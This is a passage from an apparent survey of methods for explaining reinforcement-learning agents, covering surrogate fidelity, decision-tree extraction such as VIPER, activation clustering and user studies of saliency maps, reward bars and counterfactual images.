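Researchers can measure how much an agent depends on a bypass by shutting the bypass off and seeing how well the agent still plays. Shindo and colleagues trained GRAIL's readable part alone, but only in simplified games without enemies, so the result doesn't show how much the full agent depends on its neural policy.

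## Summarising states and the fidelity that is lost

Researchers can describe an agent through named quantities even if nobody built those quantities into it. A state summary maps each observation $s$ to a short description $z$, such as "ball above paddle". Many observations share the same description. To find out how well the summary accounts for the agent's behaviour, researchers can train a surrogate to imitate the agent from $z$ alone. Like the surrogate, a person who tries to predict the agent from $z$ cannot use what the summary leaves out.

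### The limit on agreement

Suppose the agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action $a$ for the same observation. The surrogate $g$ chooses one action for each description. Among all the observations with description $z$, it can do no better than to choose the action that the agent takes most often. This limits how often the two can agree:

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_z P(z)\,P\big(a=g(z)\mid z\big)\;\le\;\sum_z P(z)\,\max_a P(a\mid z)$$

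Take 100 frames of Pong and a summary with two descriptions:

| Description | Frames | Up | Down | Stay | Best choice | Frames matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball above | 60 | 45 | 0 | 15 | Up | 45 |
| Ball below | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 | Down | 30 |

The best surrogate, this two-line rule, matches 75 of the 100 frames. Neither a larger network nor guessing would do better. If, when the ball was above, the surrogate chose "up" three quarters of the time and "stay" otherwise, it would match only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent, of those frames.

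Now suppose the agent stays still exactly when the ball is moving away from it. Adding the ball's direction to the summary splits the two groups into four, with one action in each, and the limit rises to 100 per cent. Splitting a group never lowers the limit, because the surrogate can always give the same answer for both parts. Researchers can look for missing information by comparing frames that have the same description but lead to different actions.

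A surrogate that always chose "up" would match the agent on 45 frames, so it is fairer to compare the 75 per cent with 45 per cent than with zero. The limit also depends on who was playing when the frames were collected. If every frame had its own description, the limit would be 100 per cent whatever the agent did, so researchers have to test the surrogate on new frames.

### What counts as a match

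Action agreement is only one of several ways to measure a surrogate's fidelity:

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Actions in situations from the agent's own play | Situations that only the surrogate gets into |
| Agreement on the surrogate's path | Actions in situations that the surrogate reaches when it plays | Which disagreements matter |
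| Match in return | Total reward when each of them plays | Different behaviour that earns the same reward |
| Match in computation | What each of them depends on, tested by interventions | Any dependence that nobody thought to test |

A surrogate can agree with the agent on 95 per cent of steps and still rarely match it over a long stretch of play. If its errors were independent, it would match the agent on all of 100 steps, which last about eight seconds at twelve decisions a second, in only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of runs. Real errors are not independent. If they all fell in one run out of twenty, the other 95 per cent of runs would match completely. Errors can also build up, because one wrong move may take the surrogate into a situation that its training data didn't cover.

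Many disagreements cost nothing, however, such as a wrong move in Pong while the ball is still far away. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, measure the cost of the surrogate's choice with the agent's own values:

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - Q\big(s,g(z)\big)$$

They prove that these losses, added up over the situations the surrogate reaches, equal the expected difference in return between the agent and the surrogate. If the surrogate disagrees with the agent on five steps and loses 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 point on them, it ends up one point behind.

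They also show that action agreement can rank two surrogates in the wrong order. Their example works like a long corridor, with the agent starting in the middle. A side door near the left end leads to a large prize, and the right end holds a slightly smaller one. The best policy is to walk left and take the door. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with this policy only at the door, but earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns nearly the maximum. The second surrogate is far better at earning reward, although the first is better for telling someone which way the agent will walk.

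### Decision trees extracted by VIPER

Bastani and colleagues used these costs in VIPER, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree. It builds on an older imitation method, DAgger, and repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays several games. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. The network labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and VIPER adds these examples to its data.
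3. VIPER draws training examples from the data with probability proportional to $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, the most that one wrong action could cost in that situation.
4. It fits a new tree to these examples.

Because the tree plays the games itself, its training data includes the situations that its mistakes lead to. The weighting makes the tree most accurate where mistakes do the most harm. In Pong, after 80 rounds of ten games, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAgger, which counts all disagreements equally, needed 7,967 nodes to do the same.

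The network acted on images, but the tree received only the position and velocity of the ball and the position and movements of the agent's paddle, not the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues later found that several pixel-trained Pong agents lost badly once the opponent stopped following the ball. If the network behind this tree also relied on the opponent's paddle, the tree matches the network's return perfectly but can't represent the reason for the network's moves.

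A surrogate can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues simplified the game by replacing the opponent with a wall, then extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Like the network, the tree earned the maximum reward in 50 test games. A program that checks logical formulas then found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network didn't make this mistake. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. They aimed to replace the network with the tree, and the proof is valuable for that use. As an explanation of the network, the original tree would have been wrong about those positions.

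### Trees that read sprites

Researchers chose the inputs for VIPER's Pong tree. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) extracted a tree's inputs from the pixels automatically. Their program treats the most common colour in a frame as background and joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites, the small pictures that make up the game's objects. It lists each sprite's appearance, position and velocity, and a decision tree learns to predict the agent's action from this list.

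They tested the trees on Rainbow agents in 13 games, and the table gives action agreement for six of them. For the first column, they split the data from 25 recorded episodes into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The second column is for five new episodes. For the third, they made the environment repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which varies the play. The last column is from a separate test of the features.

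| Game | Recorded games | New games | Recorded games with repeated actions | Agent's action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 90.3% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 92.8% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 98.2% | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 97.4% | 88.7% | 94.6% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 99.0% | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 86.0% |

The new games differed from the training games only in how many steps the agent waited at the start, which makes the results on them less impressive. With repeated actions, agreement fell in most games, including by 27 percentage points in Seaquest. If a tree agreed with the agent on 90 per cent of steps and its errors were independent, only about one in 38,000 runs of 100 steps would contain no mistakes. The agreement figures don't measure how well the trees would play.

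Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that the original frame can be rebuilt from its sprites, so the list of sprites loses no information. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the tree. They suspect that in Boxing the tree needed relations between objects, such as the distance between the boxers, which the list doesn't contain.

The last column comes from a test of whether the agent and the surrogate depend on the same sprites. The researchers took the sprites that mattered most to the surrogate and swapped their values with those from other frames, choosing the swap that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original action. The agent's action also changed in 72 per cent of cases on average over all 13 games. This suggests that the two models do depend on the same sprites, but the test needs a comparison with randomly chosen sprites. It also used a collection of 100 trees instead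 of the single tree that people would read.

### Rewards as the target

VIPER still copies actions, although it gives more weight to decisions where a mistake would lose more reward. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation should preserve the agent's reward instead, because training optimises reward, not any particular action. A car that steers left by 0.12 avoids an oncoming car just as well as one that steers left by 0.15, so an explanation that has to reproduce the exact number will include irrelevant details. Actions can also be ambiguous. An agent that moves right might be catching one ball or dodging another, and an explanation of the movement alone would not distinguish the two.

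To put this into practice, they trained a network to mask the observation $s$, much as Shi and colleagues had done to preserve actions. If $\tilde s$ is the masked observation, the masking network receives the reward

$$\tilde r = -D\Big(R\big(s,\pi(s)\big),\;R\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)\Big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the reward for the agent's usual action and the reward for the action it takes from the masked picture. A further term penalises visible pixels. Since gradients can't pass through the environment's reward, the researchers trained the masking network by reinforcement learning.

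In a driving simulator, masks that preserved actions kept both white lines and the yellow line between them. Masks that preserved reward usually kept only the right-hand white line. Removing the yellow line from the road hardly affected the agent's return, while removing the right-hand white line reduced it sharply. Yang and colleagues conclude that the yellow line is redundant and that action matching leads to misleading explanations.

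The first conclusion holds for how well the agent drives, but may not hold for how it chooses its actions. In another of their tests, masked pictures reproduced the agent's steering more closely when the road had yellow lines than when it had none. The yellow line therefore probably influences the exact steering angle, even though the difference earns no reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do. They compare the features found by reward matching to a safety boundary, because the agent needs those features to perform as expected.

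Reward matching works less well when rewards are rare. In their Pong games, only 1.36 per cent of steps had a nonzero reward. On most other steps, any action earns the same immediate reward, so a mask that hid the whole screen would usually pass. The researchers also propose summing rewards over several steps, which helps if the period is long enough to include the point that a stroke wins or loses. Even a perfect match in return doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does, since in the corridor example two policies that walk in opposite directions earn almost the same return.

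### Clusters of activations as states

The agent's own activations can also be used to summarise states. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 situations from deep Q-networks playing each of three Atari games, along with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in each situation. They used t-SNE to map situations with similar activations close together, coloured the points by quantities such as the ball's position, and named the resulting clusters by hand.

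In Breakout, three clusters covered the period when the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall. In the first, the ball was heading for the tunnel; in the second, it was on the right of the screen; and in the third, it was bouncing back. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. This grouping separates situations by the ball's direction, which the two-part Pong summary did not do.

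An extended version by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) turns the clusters into a small model of the agent's behaviour, called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). Its states are clusters, and its actions are "skills", each of which takes the agent from one cluster to another over any number of steps. From recorded play, the researchers estimate the probability $P_{ij}$ of going from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, the average number of steps $k_{ij}$ and the average discounted reward $R_{ij}$ along the way. Each cluster then has a value:

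$$v_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij}+\gamma^{k_{ij}}\,v_j\right)$$

Suppose "digging the tunnel" always leads to "ball above the bricks" after 50 steps and earns a discounted reward of 5 on the way. If the second cluster has a value of 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the first has a value of 5 + 0.605 × 20, or about 17.1.

The researchers used between 15 and 25 clusters, because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones were too simple. They built many candidate models and chose one using four criteria, including how closely the cluster values matched the network's estimates and how predictable the transitions were. None of 10,000 models with random clusters did better than the chosen one.

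They also tested whether the model could recognise games that were going badly. They estimated one set of transition probabilities from the highest-scoring training games and another from the lowest-scoring ones, then stopped each new game once its transitions fitted the low-scoring set better. The average reward of the games they never stopped was higher than the average for all the new games, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pac-Man. The clusters evidently preserve information about how well a game is going, although the agent itself didn't play better.

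A SAMDP doesn't specify which action the agent takes inside a cluster, so it can't reproduce the agent's individual moves. It can also make a predictable agent look random. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent fetches a ball and returns along an overlapping route. If the clusters depend only on position, they mix the outward and return journeys, and the agent seems to choose its direction by chance. Splitting the clusters by whether the agent has the ball solves the problem, but in real games nobody knows in advance which distinction is missing. The next cluster may also depend on how the agent reached the current one, which a SAMDP doesn't record.

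### Policies that receive only a code

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) directly tests whether clusters contain enough information to act on. It sorts a trained network's activations into 64 clusters and trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. The main experiments use Go on a 7-by-7 board. The input already lists which points are black, white or empty, so the network doesn't have to recognise anything in a picture.

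With clusters from a PPO agent, the new policy won 99.1 per cent of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5 per cent for the original agent. When Pravetz replaced the cluster number with another one, the policy's move changed in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. Playing random moves whenever one cluster came up, which covered 15.4 per cent of positions, reduced the wins from 100 to 51.8 per cent. The new policy has to depend on the clusters because the cluster number is its only input, so these interventions show how much it depends on each cluster but not that the original network used the same groups.

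The match in win rate is also weak evidence of fidelity. For another agent, which had learned by imitating GnuGo, every position reached in play fell into a single cluster. The summary therefore gave the new policy no information about where the stones were, yet the policy won 98 per cent of its games. Beating GnuGo on such a small board evidently takes very little knowledge of the position. Comparing the two policies move by move would be more informative.

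On Breakout, where the network received images, the same method failed. The original PPO agent earned 15.1 points per life and the policy based on its clusters earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the clusters group frames that look alike to the network but need opposite moves, depending on how the ball is travelling.

Short codes can still work for Atari games. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, reduced a Pong agent with memory to 3 memory states and 10 kinds of observation, and it still played perfectly. They trained small networks to compress the agent's features and memory into codes of −1, 0 and 1, then inserted these networks into the agent. Where performance dropped, they trained the modified agent further to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they listed the codes that occurred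 during play and merged the equivalent ones.

Two differences from PRISM could explain why their method got a better result. It keeps a memory from step to step, which can hold the ball's direction, and it can adjust the codes to preserve the agent's actions. Clustering by overall similarity isn't designed to preserve those actions, and may miss a small difference in the activations that reverses the best move. The resulting machines also showed patterns that weren't obvious from watching the agents. In some games the agent made no meaningful use of its memory, and in others it hardly used its observations and played a fixed sequence of moves.

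### Outcomes that the values don't record

People often explain an action by its intended result, as in "it moved down to return the ball". In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) set out to prove that no post hoc method can recover these intended results from an agent's Q-values.

Their example works like a building in which the agent starts by going to an upper or a lower room. Each room has one exit worth 2 points and another worth 1. Going up and going down both have a Q-value of 2, so a reader can't tell from the value of the starting position which room the agent expects to leave through. The proof assumes that the agent learns by estimating values, that the task has more than one best policy, and that the explanation can use only those values.

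These assumptions narrow the result. Once the agent has gone up, anyone who knows the building can read the Q-values for the upper room and see that the agent will take the 2-point exit. The proof therefore doesn't rule out predicting an agent's path by running it in a simulator. But Yau and colleagues are interested in the future that the agent learned to expect in training, which is built into its Q-values and can differ from what actually happens. One of their blackjack agents, trained on a small, fixed set of past hands, learned to overestimate how often another card would take it over 21. A simulation wouldn't reveal that expectation, because it would show only how the cards usually fall.

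Their remedy is to record the expected future during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a belief map $H(s,a)$, which counts how often it expects to reach every situation and take every action there, with later visits counting for less. After each step it updates the map:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current situation and action and 0 everywhere else, $a^*$ is the best action in the next situation $s'$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Q-learning uses the same rule with the reward in place of $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$. If the Q-values and expected visits all start at zero and the reward depends only on the situation and action, the Q-value is exactly the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward.

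This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, which start from random weights. Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, pole balancing and a small taxi game, none of which used images. For an agent that acts on pixels, the map would need an entry for every possible screen. Yau and colleagues suggest counting expected visits to human concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move by the pinned knight it expects later. That would make the map much smaller but lose any information the concepts don't capture.

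### Short descriptions and faithful ones

For the Pong trees, Bastani and colleagues measured how the length of the description grows with the score it has to reproduce:

| Score to reach | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, the last point takes six times as many nodes, 769 instead of 127. The smaller tree contains 63 tests, which a patient reader could work through, but the larger contains 384. The size also depends on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole, while a simulated running robot needed 9,757 to reach 96 per cent of its network's return. The method accounts for some of the size, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016),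 an early version of the work on clusters, includes the trade-off in its criteria for ranking models, which favour simple models that make the recorded play probable.

A description can also look short because it leaves out the complex part. Koul and colleagues' state machine for Pong fits in a 3-by-10 table, but a deep network still has to assign each image to one of the ten kinds of observation. At the extreme, the summary could be just "the action the agent is about to take". In Pong, this summary would have three values and an agreement limit of 100 per cent, but nobody could apply it without running the agent. A useful summary therefore also has to consist of concepts that people can check for themselves.

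A given agent may have no summary that is short, faithful and checkable. With 100 situations and three actions, there are $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, possible policies. A description made of 40 yes-or-no choices can distinguish only about $10^{12}$ of them, so most policies have no description that short. Trained agents aren't a random sample of possible policies, and the Pong results show that some of them compress very well. But ordinary training doesn't reward an agent for being easy to describe, and Koul and colleagues acknowledge that not every policy with memory will have a compact form.

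If no short summary fits all of an agent's play, researchers can still explain part of it and report how much that part covers. In the Pong example, the summary "when the ball is approaching, the agent moves towards it" is true of all 75 frames in which the ball is approaching, but does not cover the other 25.

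## What people learn from the explanations

Even a short and faithful description of an agent is useful only if people learn something from it, and most researchers don't test whether they do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a study with users. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers who do run such studies often just ask people how confident they feel or how well they understood, which measures their opinion of an explanation rather than what they can do with it.

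### What the studies measure

| Measure | What participants do | Why success may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do next | A wrong theory can fit ordinary play |
| Description | Name the agent's goal or the objects that matter to it | The same goal often allows several moves |
| Choice of agent | Pick the agent that will do better | This also takes knowledge of the game |
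| Flaw detection | Say which agent is unreliable, or why one failed | One conspicuous fault says little about the rest of the policy |
| Trust or satisfaction | Rate the agent or the explanation | People can like an explanation that is wrong |

If a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, someone who believes it follows the ball will describe its strategy wrongly but still predict most of its moves in ordinary games. Conversely, someone who knows that a Ms. Pac-Man agent is trying to survive may be unable to predict whether it will turn left or right when both corridors lead away from the ghosts.

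In their Connect 4 and Lunar Lander studies, Das and colleagues also measured how well people played the game themselves. They compared each person's average reward per move in three games before the explanations and three games after.

### Spotting a cheat and predicting a move

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur maps on 31 students, using the Breakout agent that had learned to read hint pixels and a control agent that had not. The students watched videos of both agents, first without the maps and then with them, and judged which agent had the more robust strategy:

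| | Control agent | Hint-reading agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the video alone, 67.7 per cent of the students thought the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, and with the maps the same percentage named the hint pixels. But every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents again. The experiment needed a second group that watched the plain videos twice.

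Prediction is harder. Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people, first checking that they could relate the maps to the game. Participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and they improved with practice.

In the second task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important turn, then saw either three screenshots or the three corresponding object maps. They predicted the turn correctly 58.0 per cent of the time with the maps and 56.5 per cent with the screenshots, not a significant difference. No group saw only the clip, so it is unclear whether either set of pictures helped.

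The results behind these averages varied widely between situations. In one of the ten, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. In another, the screenshots worked better. The maps left out the walls and made objects harder to identify, so each group lacked information that the other had.

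### Reward bars

A map shows which parts of the image affect a Q-value but not what the agent expects to gain or lose. Reward bars supply that information. They require an agent that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward $c$, with the ordinary Q-value as their sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent in a battle game expects one attack to earn 120 points for damaging the enemy and lose 50 for harming its own side, and another to earn 60 and lose 5. The totals, 70 and 55, show that it prefers the first attack. Bars for the separate gains and losses also show that it accepts more harm to its own side for a larger gain.

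*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared reward bars and importance maps using a small strategy game in which a tank has to attack one of four areas. The agent received seven image layers, each recording one property, such as health or which side an object was on, rather than an ordinary screen image. The 124 participants had never taken a course in AI. One group saw the game with importance maps, one with reward bars, one with both and one with neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which area the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

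Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The bars probably contributed more than the maps. All participants who saw bars, taken together, did significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also showed that the agent expected penalties for attacking its own side, although it never did so when it had another choice. This expectation was not apparent from its play. The agent had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its values still reflected those attacks. Eight participants noticed the expected penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

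Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group was consistently the most accurate. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, control participants correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

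### Choosing which scenes to show

People can watch only a small part of an agent's play, so the choice of scenes may matter as much as any explanation added to them. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested the two together. Their selection method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, looks for situations where the choice of action matters most to the agent:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\operatorname{second\,highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

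If the two best actions have Q-values of 10 and 9.8, the importance is 0.2 and the scene is probably dull, whereas Q-values of 10 and 4 give an importance of 6. An earlier version compared the best action with the worst, but this worked poorly with the nine actions in the Atari game. Some of these actions overlap, and the agents rarely used certain ones, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary.

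The method ranks 10,000 recorded situations by importance and keeps five, skipping any that look too similar to one already chosen. It includes the ten steps before and after each. For comparison, the researchers picked five situations at random, which favours common ones.

In one study, researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One earned the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw either random or selected scenes, with or without importance maps made by relevance propagation. They picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents should play for them, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

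| Measure | Random scenes | Random scenes with maps | Selected scenes | Selected scenes with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object score | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the object task | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Selecting the scenes raised the object score whether or not people had maps. It also helped people choose the better agent, though the improvement was significant only without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve any of these measures. With random scenes, maps halved the object score, but the one-sided tests could not establish that drop as significant.

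Maps may have helped people describe the agents. With selected scenes, the average score for written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because more people who saw maps noticed that the agents relied on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests that the maps did little for the object score partly because they showed which pixels affected the action, while the correct objects depended on the rewards used in training. An agent trained to eat power pills may depend mostly on the corridor around it, and an accurate map would then give little hint of its goal.

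People also misread the maps or ignored them. Fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the highlighting. In pilot tests, some people thought widely scattered highlights meant a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not learned what mattered.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a frame changed as little as possible to make the agent choose a different action. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent does not take the shortest path to a power pill. It may be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have recognised the path. If the agent takes the path when the ghost is removed from the frame, it becomes more likely that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

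Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generate such images in four steps:

1. They let the trained agent play, with a random action a fifth of the time to vary the situations, and label each frame with the agent's action. They leave out frames where the action was random, remove duplicates and balance the number of frames per action.
2. They sort the frames into one group per action. Turning a "left" frame into a "right" frame then resembles a familiar image-editing task, such as turning a horse into a zebra without changing the background.
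3. They train two networks against each other. The generator $G$ receives a frame and a target action and draws a new frame. The discriminator learns to tell drawn frames from real ones and to predict which action the agent would take.
4. To explain a decision, they give the generator the original frame and a different action. Drawing the new frame takes about a hundredth of a second.

For a frame $s$ with action $a$ and a target action $a'$, the generator minimises

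$$L_G=L_{\text{real}}-\log D\big(a'\mid G(s,a')\big)+10\,\big\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\big\rVert_1$$

averaged over the training frames. The first term penalises drawings that don't look like the game. The second penalises drawings that the discriminator $D$ doesn't associate with the target action: it is 0.11 if $D$ gives that action a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if the probability is 0.2. For the third, the generator converts its drawing back to the original action, and any difference from the original frame counts against it. If it erased an irrelevant pellet on the way, it would have trouble knowing where to put the pellet back.

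The generator uses the discriminator as a surrogate for the agent. It relies on the discriminator's prediction of how the agent will react to a drawing and never receives the agent's actual reaction, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the agent changes its action.

#### How often the action changes

An image is valid if the agent responds to it with the intended action. The table compares GANterfactual-RL with CSE (counterfactual state explanations), an earlier method by Matthew Olson and colleagues. Huber and colleagues tested three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see the player's laser cannon.

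| Agent | Valid images, GANterfactual-RL | Valid images, CSE | Unchanged pixel values, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixel values, CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal rewards | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, cannon unseen | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

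GANterfactual-RL did better for every agent, but between 30 and 54 per cent of its images failed to produce the intended action. In Ms. Pac-Man, it also altered at least a quarter of the pixel values. Most of these alterations were faint, since the average change in brightness was below 1 per cent, but the method is still far from changing only what matters. Without careful preparation of the data, the share of valid images for the first agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

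The test is slightly artificial. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how objects are moving. Huber and colleagues generate only one frame and feed it to the agent four times, so every object appears to stand still.

An image can fail this test and still be useful. In Olson and colleagues' own study, CSE images helped people tell the two Space Invaders agents apart, even though fewer than one in five of the images are valid for either agent. Huber and colleagues think the images helped because CSE leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. If the cannon never changes, people can infer that the agent ignores it, even if they don't know how the agent chooses its moves.

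#### What participants learned

Huber and colleagues showed participants five selected scenes for each Ms. Pac-Man agent. A control group saw only the scenes. The other two groups could also move a slider to turn each scene into its counterfactual image, made by CSE for one group and GANterfactual-RL for the other. For each agent, participants earned a point if they identified its most important object and no wrong ones. They then decided which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer.

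| | Control | CSE | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Agents understood, out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.20 | No higher than control |

The GANterfactual-RL group understood significantly more than the control group (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). This is among the clearest gains in understanding for any explanation of a pixel-trained agent, but the GANterfactual-RL and control groups may have differed in how attentive they were. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and none in the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual image, which couldn't apply to the control group.

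The researchers also did not describe removing failed images, so participants probably saw some pictures labelled with an action that the agent would not have taken. They still learned which object mattered, perhaps because a failed image can still change the right object, but not by enough.

Their better understanding didn't help them choose between agents, and the three groups did about equally well at that task. The survival agent lasted 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the agent with normal rewards lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036, because eating blue ghosts is risky but earns many points. Someone who correctly identified both strategies could still pick the wrong agent by assuming, as people often do, that the one that survives longer also scores more.

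#### The difference that matters

A counterfactual image can show a difference that a list of concepts would have omitted, because nobody has to label objects or decide in advance which relations matter.

The viewer has to name that difference instead. Suppose a ghost disappears from the drawn frame, two pellets fade and a smudge appears beside Ms. Pac-Man. A viewer will probably pick the ghost as the change that mattered, but the agent may have reacted to the smudge. Some participants complained about such artefacts. Even in a perfect image, the ghost could have mattered because it was close, blocked a corridor or was moving towards the agent. Researchers would need several images or changes to the game itself to separate these possibilities. A drawn frame also has no game state behind it, so a program can't find out what changed by reading the console's memory.

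*SAFE-RL* (2024) reports images with fewer changed pixels, but did not test them on people. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactuals for reinforcement-learning agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. *SAFE-RL* is an exception because it uses a highway simulator, though the simulator is still simplified. *ACTER* (2024) also used a highway task. It showed non-experts how different earlier actions could have prevented a car crash, but these explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failures. Participants had to follow a series of situations and actions, which is probably harder than comparing two versions of one frame.

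### Confidence without accuracy

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could tell what an agent is trying to do, a more basic question than which object matters to it. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on images with four goals: eat dots, eat power pills and blue ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing among the four goals would be right 25 per cent of the time.

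| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Importance map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video worked reasonably well for every goal. It showed the agent acting over many steps, and the study had no group that watched ordinary play for comparison, so the advantage may come just from seeing more behaviour. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, because only that goal had negative rewards. With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, so people seem to have had firm but mistaken ideas about what each kind of agent needs to look at.

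People's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. They thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they named the right goal about half as often with the sentence. They were "very confident" in 48 of their answers with the sentence, and 20.8 per cent of those were right. With SARFA maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 23.9 per cent of those were right. This is clear evidence of overconfidence, but not that the explanations caused it, because nobody rated their confidence without an explanation.

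*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* provides a better test of unfaithful explanations. It had 29 participants predict the next move of an agent in a simulated rescue mission. The agent received structured data rather than images. One kind of explanation came from a language model given the relevant rules from a decision tree that imitated the agent. The other came from the same model given only examples of the agent's behaviour, and an earlier check had found that these explanations often described the wrong strategy.

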